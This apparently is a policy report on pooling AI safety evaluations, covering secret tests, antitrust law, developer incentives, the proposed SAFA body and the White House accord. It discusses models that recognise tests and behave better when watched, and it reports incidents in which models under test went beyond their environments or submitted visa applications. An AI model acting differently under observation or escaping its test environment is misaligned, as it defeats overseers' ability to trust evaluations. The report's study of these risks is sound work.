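If those problems can be solved, Anthropic, for example, could use the method to run its secret tests on a rival's unreleased model, such as OpenAI's, without sharing the questions or receiving the weights. An enclave could also search a developer's training data for an evaluator's questions and report only the number of matches. That would catch direct copies, but training data are enormous and paraphrases would still be hard to find.

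### What a sealed test can miss

An enclave keeps a test's questions secret but doesn't fix flaws in its design. Computing's *Experts uncover flaws in hundreds of AI safety and performance tests* reports that only 16 percent of the tests in one review included any measure of uncertainty or statistical testing. Some tried to measure qualities such as "harmlessness" without clearly defining them. Even if the questions stay secret, the evaluator doesn't know what a score on such a test means.

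Keeping a test secret can also let errors persist. In June 2026, Epoch corrected errors in 42 percent of the FrontierMath problems, about 19 months after announcing the test. It had published only 12 of the 338 problems in the corrected version, so few outsiders could have helped find the errors. A careful owner can repair a hidden test, as Epoch did, but people were comparing models on a faulty test until then.

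Schaeffer and colleagues found a different kind of mistake in public software. A popular program for running AI tests gave the MATH test's own reference solutions a score of about 70 percent instead of 100. They worked with its developers to correct the mistake. Anyone could have made the same check, because the program and the solutions were public. The prompts in the double-blind pilot were new, but that also meant nobody had yet seen which ones confused models.

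A model may detect that it is being tested even if it has never seen the questions, for example because the scenario is too tidy or the fake company emails all point towards the same temptation. It might then behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic released Petri 2.0 partly to address this problem.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the situations it classifies as real and 1 percent of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 80 percent of an evaluator's scenarios as tests, the evaluator will see misbehaviour in 2.8 percent of all its scenarios. If it classifies only 5 percent of real situations as tests, it will misbehave in about 9.6 percent of real situations. Keeping the questions secret from the developer would not close this gap.

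Pooling scenarios and transcripts could make future models better at recognising tests if some of that material ends up in training data. Tests built from the same scenario template would also share its weaknesses. But pooling would help developers notice the problem. A developer that sees signs that the model suspects a test in 3 of its 200 transcripts may ignore them, but if six developers find the same pattern, they have a reason to redesign the test. They could share how often a model mentioned being tested, and which features gave the test away, without exchanging full transcripts.

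### How much to keep secret

Regulators and outside scientists could examine the kidney consortium's evidence. An AI test that outsiders can't inspect gets much less scrutiny. But if a test is fully public, models may train on it, and it may soon measure what they have memorized. A public biology test could also help someone hurt people. Neither full secrecy nor full publication works for every part of an evaluation.

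The case for secrecy is strongest for official questions in current use and for dangerous answers. It is much weaker for the test's purpose, the number of questions, the scoring rules, the graders' error rate and the funders' names. Outsiders need these details to judge whether a score means anything. The details give developers little to memorise, though knowing the exact scoring rules may help them game a test.

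Evaluators could also publish harmless question sets when they retire them, along with every model's responses. Later models would probably train on the material, making it useless for testing them, but other researchers could still look for bad questions and rescore the old responses. Hazardous sets would have to stay confidential after retirement. A second evaluator with its own biology or security experts could instead score a random sample of the responses to those sets and publish how often it disagreed with the first evaluator.

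## Antitrust law and joint safety work, 2024 to 2026

Even if rival developers find a secure way to share their tests, their lawyers still have to decide whether it is legal. Agreements between competitors draw antitrust scrutiny because companies that cooperate on one thing may also agree to raise prices or hold back a better product. In 2026, AI developers asked the US government for an exemption covering safety work. Most of the dispute has been about agreements to slow AI down, which carry much more legal risk than pooling test results.

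### How US law treats agreements between rivals

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains the two main ways courts apply it. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up a market, are illegal *per se*, so a court condemns them without considering any benefits. For most others, courts use the "rule of reason" and weigh the harm to competition against the benefits.

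A safety motive may not make an agreement legal under either test. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that companies can't defend an agreement under the rule of reason by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

A plaintiff who wins a private antitrust case can normally recover three times the actual damage. If a joint project cost customers $10 million, its members could owe $30 million.

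The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 reduces this risk for joint research, including experiments, testing and the exchange of research data. Courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason. If the members also notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing their agreement, plaintiffs can recover only actual damages, or $10 million in the example. Since 2004 the law has given similar protection to bodies that develop standards through an open and balanced process, but not to the companies that take part.

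The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* records a December 2024 filing by MLCommons that extended the Act's limit on antitrust damages to new members. The engineering standards body IEEE has filed under the Act since 2004, according to another Department of Justice notice. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so registering a consortium would not protect its members if they agreed to delay a model.

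### Four kinds of cooperation

The table gives the likely treatment of four things that AI developers might do. The details of a real agreement could change the answer.

| Action | Likely treatment | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a test method | Little risk, because a company can do it without any agreement | A private promise by rivals to use only that method |
| Pooling evaluation results | Rule of reason | Including prices, costs or launch plans |
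| Agreeing on a minimum safety score | Usually the rule of reason, as for other technical standards | Promising not to sell models that score lower, or choosing a test that shuts out smaller rivals |
| Agreeing to delay a release | Possibly illegal *per se*, as a limit on output | The delay is itself the restriction |

Pooling results before a model's release can reveal a developer's plans to its rivals. Suppose three developers send a neutral host their scores on 500 biology questions. If the models are already on sale, the scores reveal little about anyone's plans. If a developer sends scores for an unreleased model two weeks before launch, its rivals may learn how capable the model is and roughly when to expect it. The host could reduce this risk by holding back recent results.

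A consortium with a neutral host can still produce a biased standard. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable for a letter implying that a company's boiler safety device was unsafe. Employees of a competing manufacturer had helped arrange the letter, and one of them volunteered on the society's boiler committee. An AI standards body could face a similar claim if one developer's staff shaped a test to make a rival's model fail.

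Agreements to delay a release are the hardest case. Any company may postpone its own model, but if it agrees with a rival that both will wait, customers could be left paying for older products. For example, two developers might each have planned to undercut the other with a new model. If both wait six months, they can keep charging their current prices, even if neither intended that.

### Why drug consortia carried less risk

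C-Path's published accounts of its early projects focus on science and data contracts, with little about antitrust. The kind of information the companies shared made an antitrust challenge less likely. Members of the kidney consortium exchanged laboratory methods, and the Alzheimer's coalition pooled mostly placebo records. Neither project required companies to discuss prices, and each company still decided for itself which drugs to develop and when to sell them.

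The kidney consortium's patent rules also protected competition between members by preventing any of them from using the joint work to shut the others out. A company could patent a method developed through the collaboration but had to give the other members access, according to Pink Sheet's *Critical Path Consortium To Allow Patents But Preserve Access For Partners*.

Some medical consortia also register under the 1993 Act. BioMaP, which works on drug manufacturing rather than testing, first filed in January 2024, according to a Department of Justice notice.

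### From withdrawn guidelines to a bill

Until December 2024, companies could consult guidelines that the Justice Department and the FTC had published in 2000. These described how the agencies would judge a collaboration and set out "safety zones" for collaborations they would not normally challenge. One zone covered projects whose members together held no more than 20 percent of the market, which would probably have excluded a group of the leading AI developers. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent groups could do similar work.

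The agencies considered the guidelines outdated and withdrew them without offering a replacement. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now the agency's chair, voted against the withdrawal. A 2014 statement on sharing information about cyberattacks stayed in force, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank.

In 2026 the agencies asked for comments on new guidelines. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that RAND, CEI and several others urged the agencies to cover AI security. In April the administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation (training a model on a rival's answers).

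Congress was considering stronger protection by then. On 18 June, Representative Bob Latta, a Republican, proposed an antitrust exemption in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would have let companies share information about serious AI risks, including to coordinate a delay, if they first notified the Justice Department and the FTC. Either agency could have ended the protection if it decided that the companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition.

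On 23 July, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a revised version in the U.S. Senate, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. Latta and George Whitesides, a Democrat, led a companion bill in the House. A summary of the bill from Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, lists Google among the supporters.

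### What the Schiff and Banks bill would allow

The bill would create a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects conduct meeting stated conditions. It covers six kinds of risk:

- theft, distillation or use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
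- a substantial loss of people's ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI system
- AI improving itself, or helping to improve other AI, in a way that creates one of the risks above
- unauthorised access that creates one of these risks or benefits one of the four countries

Companies could exchange information, data, software, staff and other help to evaluate or reduce these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI, which goes further than the June amendment's wording about exchanging information. For a delay, they would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in advance, describing the risk and the planned restriction. They would not need permission, and the bill sets no waiting period.

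To be protected, a company would have to show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and exclusively for a security purpose, meaning that no more than an insubstantial part of the activity served another purpose. A company receiving information would also need internal controls to limit other uses. A company could still be sued, because the exemption is a defence it would have to raise and prove in court.

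The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the cooperation if the companies failed to prove that it met the conditions. A court could also stop cooperation that met the conditions if the government showed that the cooperation would probably increase AI security risks overall.

The information-sharing exemption does not permit price-fixing, dividing up a market, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information. Schiff's office presents most of these as general limits on the bill, but in the text they apply only to information sharing. Companies that agreed to a delay would have to rely on the security-purpose test to show that it wasn't a disguised way of protecting prices. The department would also have to keep their notice confidential, so customers might never learn of an agreement they could challenge.

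### Would the bill cover ordinary evaluation research?

The bill lists "evaluating" and "testing" as protected purposes, but only for the six risks, so on a plain reading it does not cover many common AI evaluations.

| Results that developers might pool | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Hazardous virology questions or hacking tasks | Yes |
| Tests of whether a model resists shutdown or evades monitoring | Yes |
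| Programming and AI research tasks | Only if the purpose is to study a listed risk, such as dangerous self-improvement |
| Hate speech, defamation or poor medical advice | Generally no |
| General knowledge and reasoning | Generally no |

The exemption would therefore cover only part of a collection as broad as AILuminate. It would apply to the prompts about biological weapons but not to most of those about privacy or intellectual property. A developer could not rely on the exemption if it also used the pooled results to improve a product.

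The bill's exclusive-purpose requirement would also be a poor fit for a database like C-Path's, which became useful partly because outside researchers could use it to study new questions. A data pool under the bill would need a narrower set of permitted uses, or at least separate rules for the hazardous tests. But the bill would not make other research illegal. The rule of reason would still apply to it, and a consortium could still register under the 1993 Act.

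### The defence bill and the administration's objections

Supporters also tried to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill. Senators had secured a narrow version earlier in 2026, before further negotiations, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

The idea became more controversial in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development and for antitrust permission to let rivals coordinate the slowdown. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption and new regulations at the same time. New rules could keep smaller competitors out while the exemption let the leaders cooperate. Ferguson was speaking personally and noted that President Trump would set AI policy.

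The administration later called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. It may not oppose all cooperation, since it had promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation.

The companies also faced a private lawsuit. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a claim that the four coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. The claim doesn't prove they had such an agreement, but it shows why a company might worry even if the FTC didn't want to sue.

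The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by 15 October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A month later, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) still urged Congress to finish it. In early December there was no public sign that Congress had enacted an AI exemption through either bill, or that the agencies had replaced their guidelines.

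### Is an exemption necessary?

The strongest evidence that legal fear prevents useful work is testimony from Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum. He said members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and because of antitrust concerns "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". According to Just Security, researchers may need a lengthy legal review before contacting a counterpart at another company. Getting advice from the agencies often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent security problem.

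Fear of antitrust liability can also affect who takes part and what they share. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that existing guidance leaves companies unsure about sharing user data and other information that could affect prices. Felstead suggests that similar worries may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic used only released models when they tested each other's models in 2025.

Much of this evidence comes from companies and supporters of the bill. The Just Security article is by people who had helped develop an earlier proposal and worked for a group that advised the sponsors. A company that doesn't want to share may also find it convenient to blame the law. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, said that with legal protection companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent", according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides.

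Opponents of an exemption point out that current law already allows much joint safety work. The Forum's members exchange jailbreaks, and MLCommons has run joint tests for years. Courts can weigh the benefits of a real research project, and the 1993 Act limits the damages its members would owe if the project violated antitrust law. Opponents add that a broad exemption would also protect agreements that deserve a challenge. This is a good argument about pooled test results, but companies that want to agree on a delay will find little reassurance in it.

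Some cooperation has drawn legal criticism even though it involved no agreed delay. In 2026, Anthropic gave Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others early access to its Mythos model so that they could find and fix security flaws. ProMarket argued that the group risked violating the Sherman Act. A cautious lawyer might take this accusation seriously, even though it is not a court judgment.

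The agencies could settle many of these doubts with guidance, which they can revise more easily than Congress can amend a law. In 2014 they said that antitrust should not block legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. CEI wants them to update that statement to include AI-specific threats, such as hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent. The agencies can also review a particular plan, which would suit a consortium that had already written down what it would collect and who would see it.

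But guidance wouldn't stop private plaintiffs or state governments from suing. Congress passed an antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threat information in December 2015, 20 months after the agencies' statement, partly because companies were still uncertain. Supporters of the new bill want a similar exemption for AI. The 2015 law did not cover coordinated delays, though, so it is a better precedent for sharing attack data than for slowing development.

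The concern about helping incumbents is also strongest for delays. Leading developers could use a safety agreement to avoid competing on new features, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the danger was real. The bill's burden of proof and advance notice would make abuse harder. Smaller companies could use the exemption too, but would gain little from it if new regulations kept them out of the market.

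For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts in November whether agreements to slow or coordinate AI releases needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance. One warned that industries had often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. The Chamber chose the panel and published the responses without names, so they don't measure opinion across the field. It also didn't ask about pooling test results, for which the case for an exemption is weaker.

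A consortium that only pools evaluation results would probably get most of the protection it needs from registration and a favourable Justice Department review. Its members would still have to avoid sharing prices and launch plans.

### How EU law differs

EU treaty law also bans agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts any agreement that promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves enough competition in the market.

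A separate EU regulation automatically exempts many joint research agreements. Competitors' combined market share generally can't exceed 25 percent, and all parties must have access to the final results. Agreements to limit output usually lose this protection. A group of leading AI developers might therefore have to rely on the general exception and assess its own agreement. If its assessment was wrong, private plaintiffs could seek compensation for their losses but not the triple damages available in the US.

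## Whether frontier AI developers have reason to share

Antitrust law allows AI developers to pool many kinds of test results, but they still need a reason to do it. A developer will share if it expects to gain more than it loses, which depends on what it shares, who sees it and what happens to companies that refuse.

### What a developer could gain or lose

Sharing tests could save developers money, because companies that worry about the same danger often build similar ones. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, and developers ran 68 percent of them. Sharing could also make developers' safety claims more believable. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) lists greater confidence in such claims, independent methods and extra expertise among the benefits of outside assessment. A shared test could offer the same benefits if someone other than the developer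 ran it.

A company that contributes early can also influence the standard. In May 2026, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* set out the company's lessons from outside testing, partly to inform new standards. If other companies adopt a developer's method, the developer doesn't have to rebuild its tests to fit theirs.

Developers can also suffer from a competitor's accident. In the autumn of 2026, an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The incident prompted the first action by the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. By 16 October, the task force was telling AI labs in general to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A developer whose warning helps a rival avoid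 an accident may therefore save itself some trouble too.

Developers also have reasons not to share. Competitors can learn from test records what an unreleased model can do and get hints about how its developer trained it. A bad result can embarrass the company. If the model later hurts someone, the victim's lawyers could use a shared record to show that the company knew about the danger. And a rival that receives a list of the model's weaknesses can fix the same ones in its own product without paying to find them.

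### A game with two developers

Suppose developers A and B can each share their safety test results. Sharing is worth 3 million dollars to the company that does it, mainly in credibility, and 3 million to the other company, which learns from the results. It costs the sharing company 4 million in staff time, bad publicity and lost secrets. The table gives A's net gain first and B's second, in millions of dollars.

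| | B shares | B doesn't share |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A doesn't share | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B shares, A gets 3 million by holding back and 2 million by sharing. If B holds back, A gets nothing by also holding back and loses 1 million by sharing. A is better off holding back in both cases, and so is B. They therefore both hold back and get nothing, although each would have had 2 million if both had shared.

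Now suppose a large customer, such as a government department, takes away business worth 2 million from any developer that doesn't share. A fine of 2 million would have the same effect.

| | B shares | B doesn't share |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| A doesn't share | 1, −1 | −2, −2 |

Sharing is now the better choice whatever the other company does. The expected penalty only has to exceed 1 million, the difference between what sharing costs a company and what its own results are worth to it. A fine of 2 million that regulators impose on 40 percent of offenders isn't enough, because it costs an offender 0.8 million on average.

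A neutral host could get the same outcome without a penalty by collecting both companies' results and releasing them only when both sets had arrived. Neither company could then get the other's results without sharing its own, so each would choose between 2 million and zero. In C-Path's Alzheimer's coalition, by contrast, members could use the database without contributing.

Repeated exchanges help too, because a company that holds back can lose access next time. If there is always a 50 percent chance of another round, a company that keeps sharing can expect 4 million in total, compared with 3 million if it holds back once and the other company cuts it off. This deters holding back only if the other company can detect it, which is hard when a company sends most of its results and leaves out the worst ones.

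The example assumes that the two developers are equally advanced. If A is well ahead, its results may reveal more, so sharing might cost it 6 million instead of 4 million. A would then gain nothing even if B shared, and the host's rule would give it no reason to join. To change that, the penalty for staying out would have to exceed 3 million. Companies may agree more easily when none of them knows who will lead a year later.

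### Methods, results, transcripts and incident reports

The balance differs for each kind of information. The invented numbers below illustrate how the decision can change. The last two columns give a company's net gain if it shares alone and if both companies share.

| What the company shares | Value to itself | Value to the rival | Cost to itself | Net gain, sharing alone | Net gain, both sharing |
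|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Results | 3 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 2 |
| Incident reports | 1 | 4 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| Transcripts | 2 | 5 | 6 | −4 | 1 |

Evaluation methods are worth sharing even if no other developer shares theirs. Anthropic, for example, has published several testing tools without asking for anything in return. The main exception is methods that depend on secret test questions.

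Whether developers have reason to share **results** is less clear. They already publish many of their results, but they choose which ones. The economist Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that good performers can sometimes force everyone else to disclose. Suppose three models fail 2, 6 and 10 percent of a safety test. If nobody publishes, buyers who know only the range assume a failure rate of 6 percent for each, so the developer at 2 percent gains by publishing. Buyers then expect the other two to average 8 percent, so the developer at 6 percent publishes as well, and everyone can work out the third result.

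For this to happen, buyers have to trust the figures, compare them and care about the difference. Developers currently use different tests and setups, so a missing score needn't look suspicious. If they all agreed on one test, a company would find it harder to justify leaving out its score.

Incident reports help rivals most when they arrive early, but that is also when they embarrass the company that sends them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed incidents in 2026 in which models under test got into outside systems or went beyond their test environments. A confidential warning after the first case would have let the other companies check their own setups. Published accounts don't show whether anyone sent one.

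A host can make reporting less risky for developers by removing names. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that the company under review and the body overseeing its evaluator get the full findings, while others get anonymized information on, for example, recurring failures. Anonymity would suit a problem that a company found privately, but it wouldn't hide one in which the model had already contacted a government website.

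Transcripts are the hardest to share. Other researchers could use them to study new questions, as they did with C-Path's patient records, but a competitor could also train its model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes a similar tension in outside testing, where evaluators need access to a system that its developer wants to keep private. A secure enclave could let rivals search a set of transcripts and export only totals, which would make sharing less risky but also less useful.

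### How companies responded to outside findings

Developers' incentives to share depend partly on whether a bad result harms them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, offers some evidence. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

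The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. The researchers then checked whether the company had publicly made a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly linked it to the finding.

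They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 percent. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Companies may have addressed some of the 86 percent of risks for which the study found no response. The study would miss a fix if the company made it quietly or announced it without crediting the evaluator. Companies have understandable reasons to say little, since a detailed announcement can help attackers or make the company look careless. The study also can't show whether the 25 documented responses would have happened without the outside report.

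Even so, going by the figures, outsiders probably can't count on publicity to produce a visible response. If a bad result rarely forces a developer to do anything in public, sharing it may do the developer less harm than it fears. But refusing to share may also do it little harm, so public criticism is a weak substitute for the penalty in the second table.

The drug companies faced much more pressure to answer because the kidney consortium couldn't get its markers qualified without addressing the regulators' questions. Casper and colleagues also look to older industries, including drugs, energy and finance, and recommend formal rules on access, response, repair and follow-up.

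### The planned standards body

On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company didn't need an antitrust waiver for its safety work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). This seems to conflict with the Frontier Model Forum's testimony that antitrust concerns had stopped its members from discussing how to counter distillation, but OpenAI may have had in mind subjects that carry less antitrust risk.

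The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* had reported two days earlier that the three companies were in talks before Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for coordinated testing. According to the news agency AFP, the idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

OpenAI has confirmed that the companies are working on a standards body, but most of the details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). 李, summarising that report, lists four main tasks:

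- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises
- certifying independent auditors

Common rules for incident reports could make them easier to share. But none of the four tasks involves pooling results or transcripts, so SAFA could complete all four without building anything like C-Path's database.

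FINRA, the proposed model for SAFA, has powers that a purely private body would lack. US law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine members or expel them from the business. A federal agency oversees it. Stan notes that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers. Without a law behind it, SAFA could expel a company, but expulsion would matter only if customers, insurers or governments cared about membership.

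The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight. According to Stan, the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李 adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. The two accounts are compatible but rest on the same anonymous sources.

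The working group had considered several people for senior posts, including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the US testing centre. The group hadn't approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano would both bring expertise, but Barnes would be helping to oversee a market in which METR works, and Christiano has a tie to a founding company.

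By early December there was no public sign that SAFA had launched, chosen a leader or published a standard. The three companies hadn't published a joint test either.

### The White House accord

The government did get written promises from a broader group of companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Elon Musk's AI business signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino lists Musk's company as xAI, while reports from December call it SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, are not listed as signatories.

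The accord calls for four layers of checks at each company. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they get into other systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the controls work, and so does an independent outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members oversees all of this and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

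The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

It originally had no deadlines. The companies met the task force on 3 December, and the White House published the following dates that evening (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Date | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team |
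| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet to check its progress |

The wording allows for delay. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim" to hold the board meeting. They must hire an auditor by the end of the year, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. Neither account mentions a penalty for missing a deadline, or any duty to share an auditor's findings with the other five companies.

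The accord could still make sharing easier. If six auditors checked for the same problem, such as models reaching outside their test environments, they could compare anonymous findings without the developers exchanging records directly. The companies could agree to this at their regular meetings, but they haven't announced plans to do so.

### What independent evaluators want

The value of an auditor's report depends heavily on who controls it. In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and people who run evaluation groups, then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

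The letter, published on 18 September, sets five conditions. The first is that evaluators must be independent, with full control over what they write. Frontier developers must not own or govern them, do other significant business with them or pay them according to what they find. Each company should also use several evaluators with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.

Under the letter's proposals, evaluators could publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies could remove sensitive material only within a time limit and for a few reasons, such as security or privacy. Protection from retaliation would include funding that continues after an unflattering report. Evaluators would also have the same access as a company's most trusted employees doing similar work, except to the sensitive data of customers and other outsiders.

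These conditions make an outside review riskier for the developer, which can't suppress a bad result, but they also make a good result more believable. An exit clause reduces both the risk and the credibility. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that such a clause can let a developer keep adverse findings from the public, who learn only that a review took place. If companies used the clause only after bad reviews, readers could guess that a review had gone badly, but they still wouldn't know what was wrong.

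Some developers have accepted more independence than this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report* and let it publish without their approval. METR did remove some supporting context without marking every omission. Still, four leading rivals gave sensitive information to one outside group, which is probably a better precedent for a consortium than their general statements of support.

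It is hard to find evaluators whom everyone trusts. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety research. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* argues that evaluators also have an incentive to look for frightening abilities, because those findings attract attention from the media and company founders. Leicht suggests separating the groups that run tests from those that campaign for mandatory testing. A consortium could help by paying for routine tests that don't attract such attention.

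### What disclosure laws add

State laws supply some of the pressure that the accord lacks. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). From 1 January 2027, New York's law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes an Illinois law, SB 315, that will require annual independent audits from 2028.

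These laws strengthen the incentive to share incident reports more than the incentive to share anything else. A company that has to tell a state about an incident has less left to hide, so it gives up less by warning its rivals. But the penalties alone may be too small to matter. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company the law covers.

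The laws also rely heavily on documents the companies write. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and noted that new laws increasingly build these frameworks into reporting requirements. A company that expects a state to hold it to its framework has a reason to make fewer specific promises. A shared standard would reduce this problem by describing the tests in the same terms for everyone.

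In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These requirements give developers a reason to keep good records, and the maximum fine, 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, is much larger than under US state laws. But the records go to the regulator, which must protect trade secrets. Neither the EU nor the states require developers to share test data with one another.

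Much still depends on enforcement. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi et al. (2026) argue that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

Some developers want federal rules of this kind. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed writing the California, New York and Illinois requirements into federal law, which would override the state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). In the example, a penalty that applied to both companies would leave each with 2 million dollars instead of nothing, so a developer could sincerely want a rule requiring something it wouldn't do alone. It could also want a single set of rules because one is cheaper to comply with than three, or because it expects federal rules to be weaker.

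### Can the industry police itself?

Companies have broken or weakened voluntary promises before. In July 2026, NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* reported on an outside review that found leading developers had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols. According to Stan, Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. According to 李, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical about SAFA and said that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new body to answer public concern about a risk.

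Supporters can reply that the alternative in Washington was a stalled executive order, not a strong regulator. A private body can write standards while politicians argue, and governments can adopt them later, much as the FDA eventually required CDISC's formats. The accord says that its measures may eventually belong in law. Outsiders can also check whether companies meet its deadlines. A company that hasn't hired an auditor by 1 January 2027 will stand out among the six. It is less certain that the company would care, given how few public responses Casper and colleagues found.

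Smaller companies have a different complaint. The planners expect to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of SAFA's first round of evaluations, although its standards could apply to them once their models became capable enough. This would spare them some costs at first, but they might later have to pass tests that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had designed around their own products. A $5 million audit would take 0.1 percent of a developer's annual revenue if it earned $5 billion and 10 percent if it earned $50 million.

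A revenue threshold like New York's would protect the smallest developers from the cost, but it wouldn't give them a say in the standard. SAFA could give them one by opening its drafts to public comment and reserving votes for smaller companies and outside scientists. Its planners haven't yet settled its membership rules.
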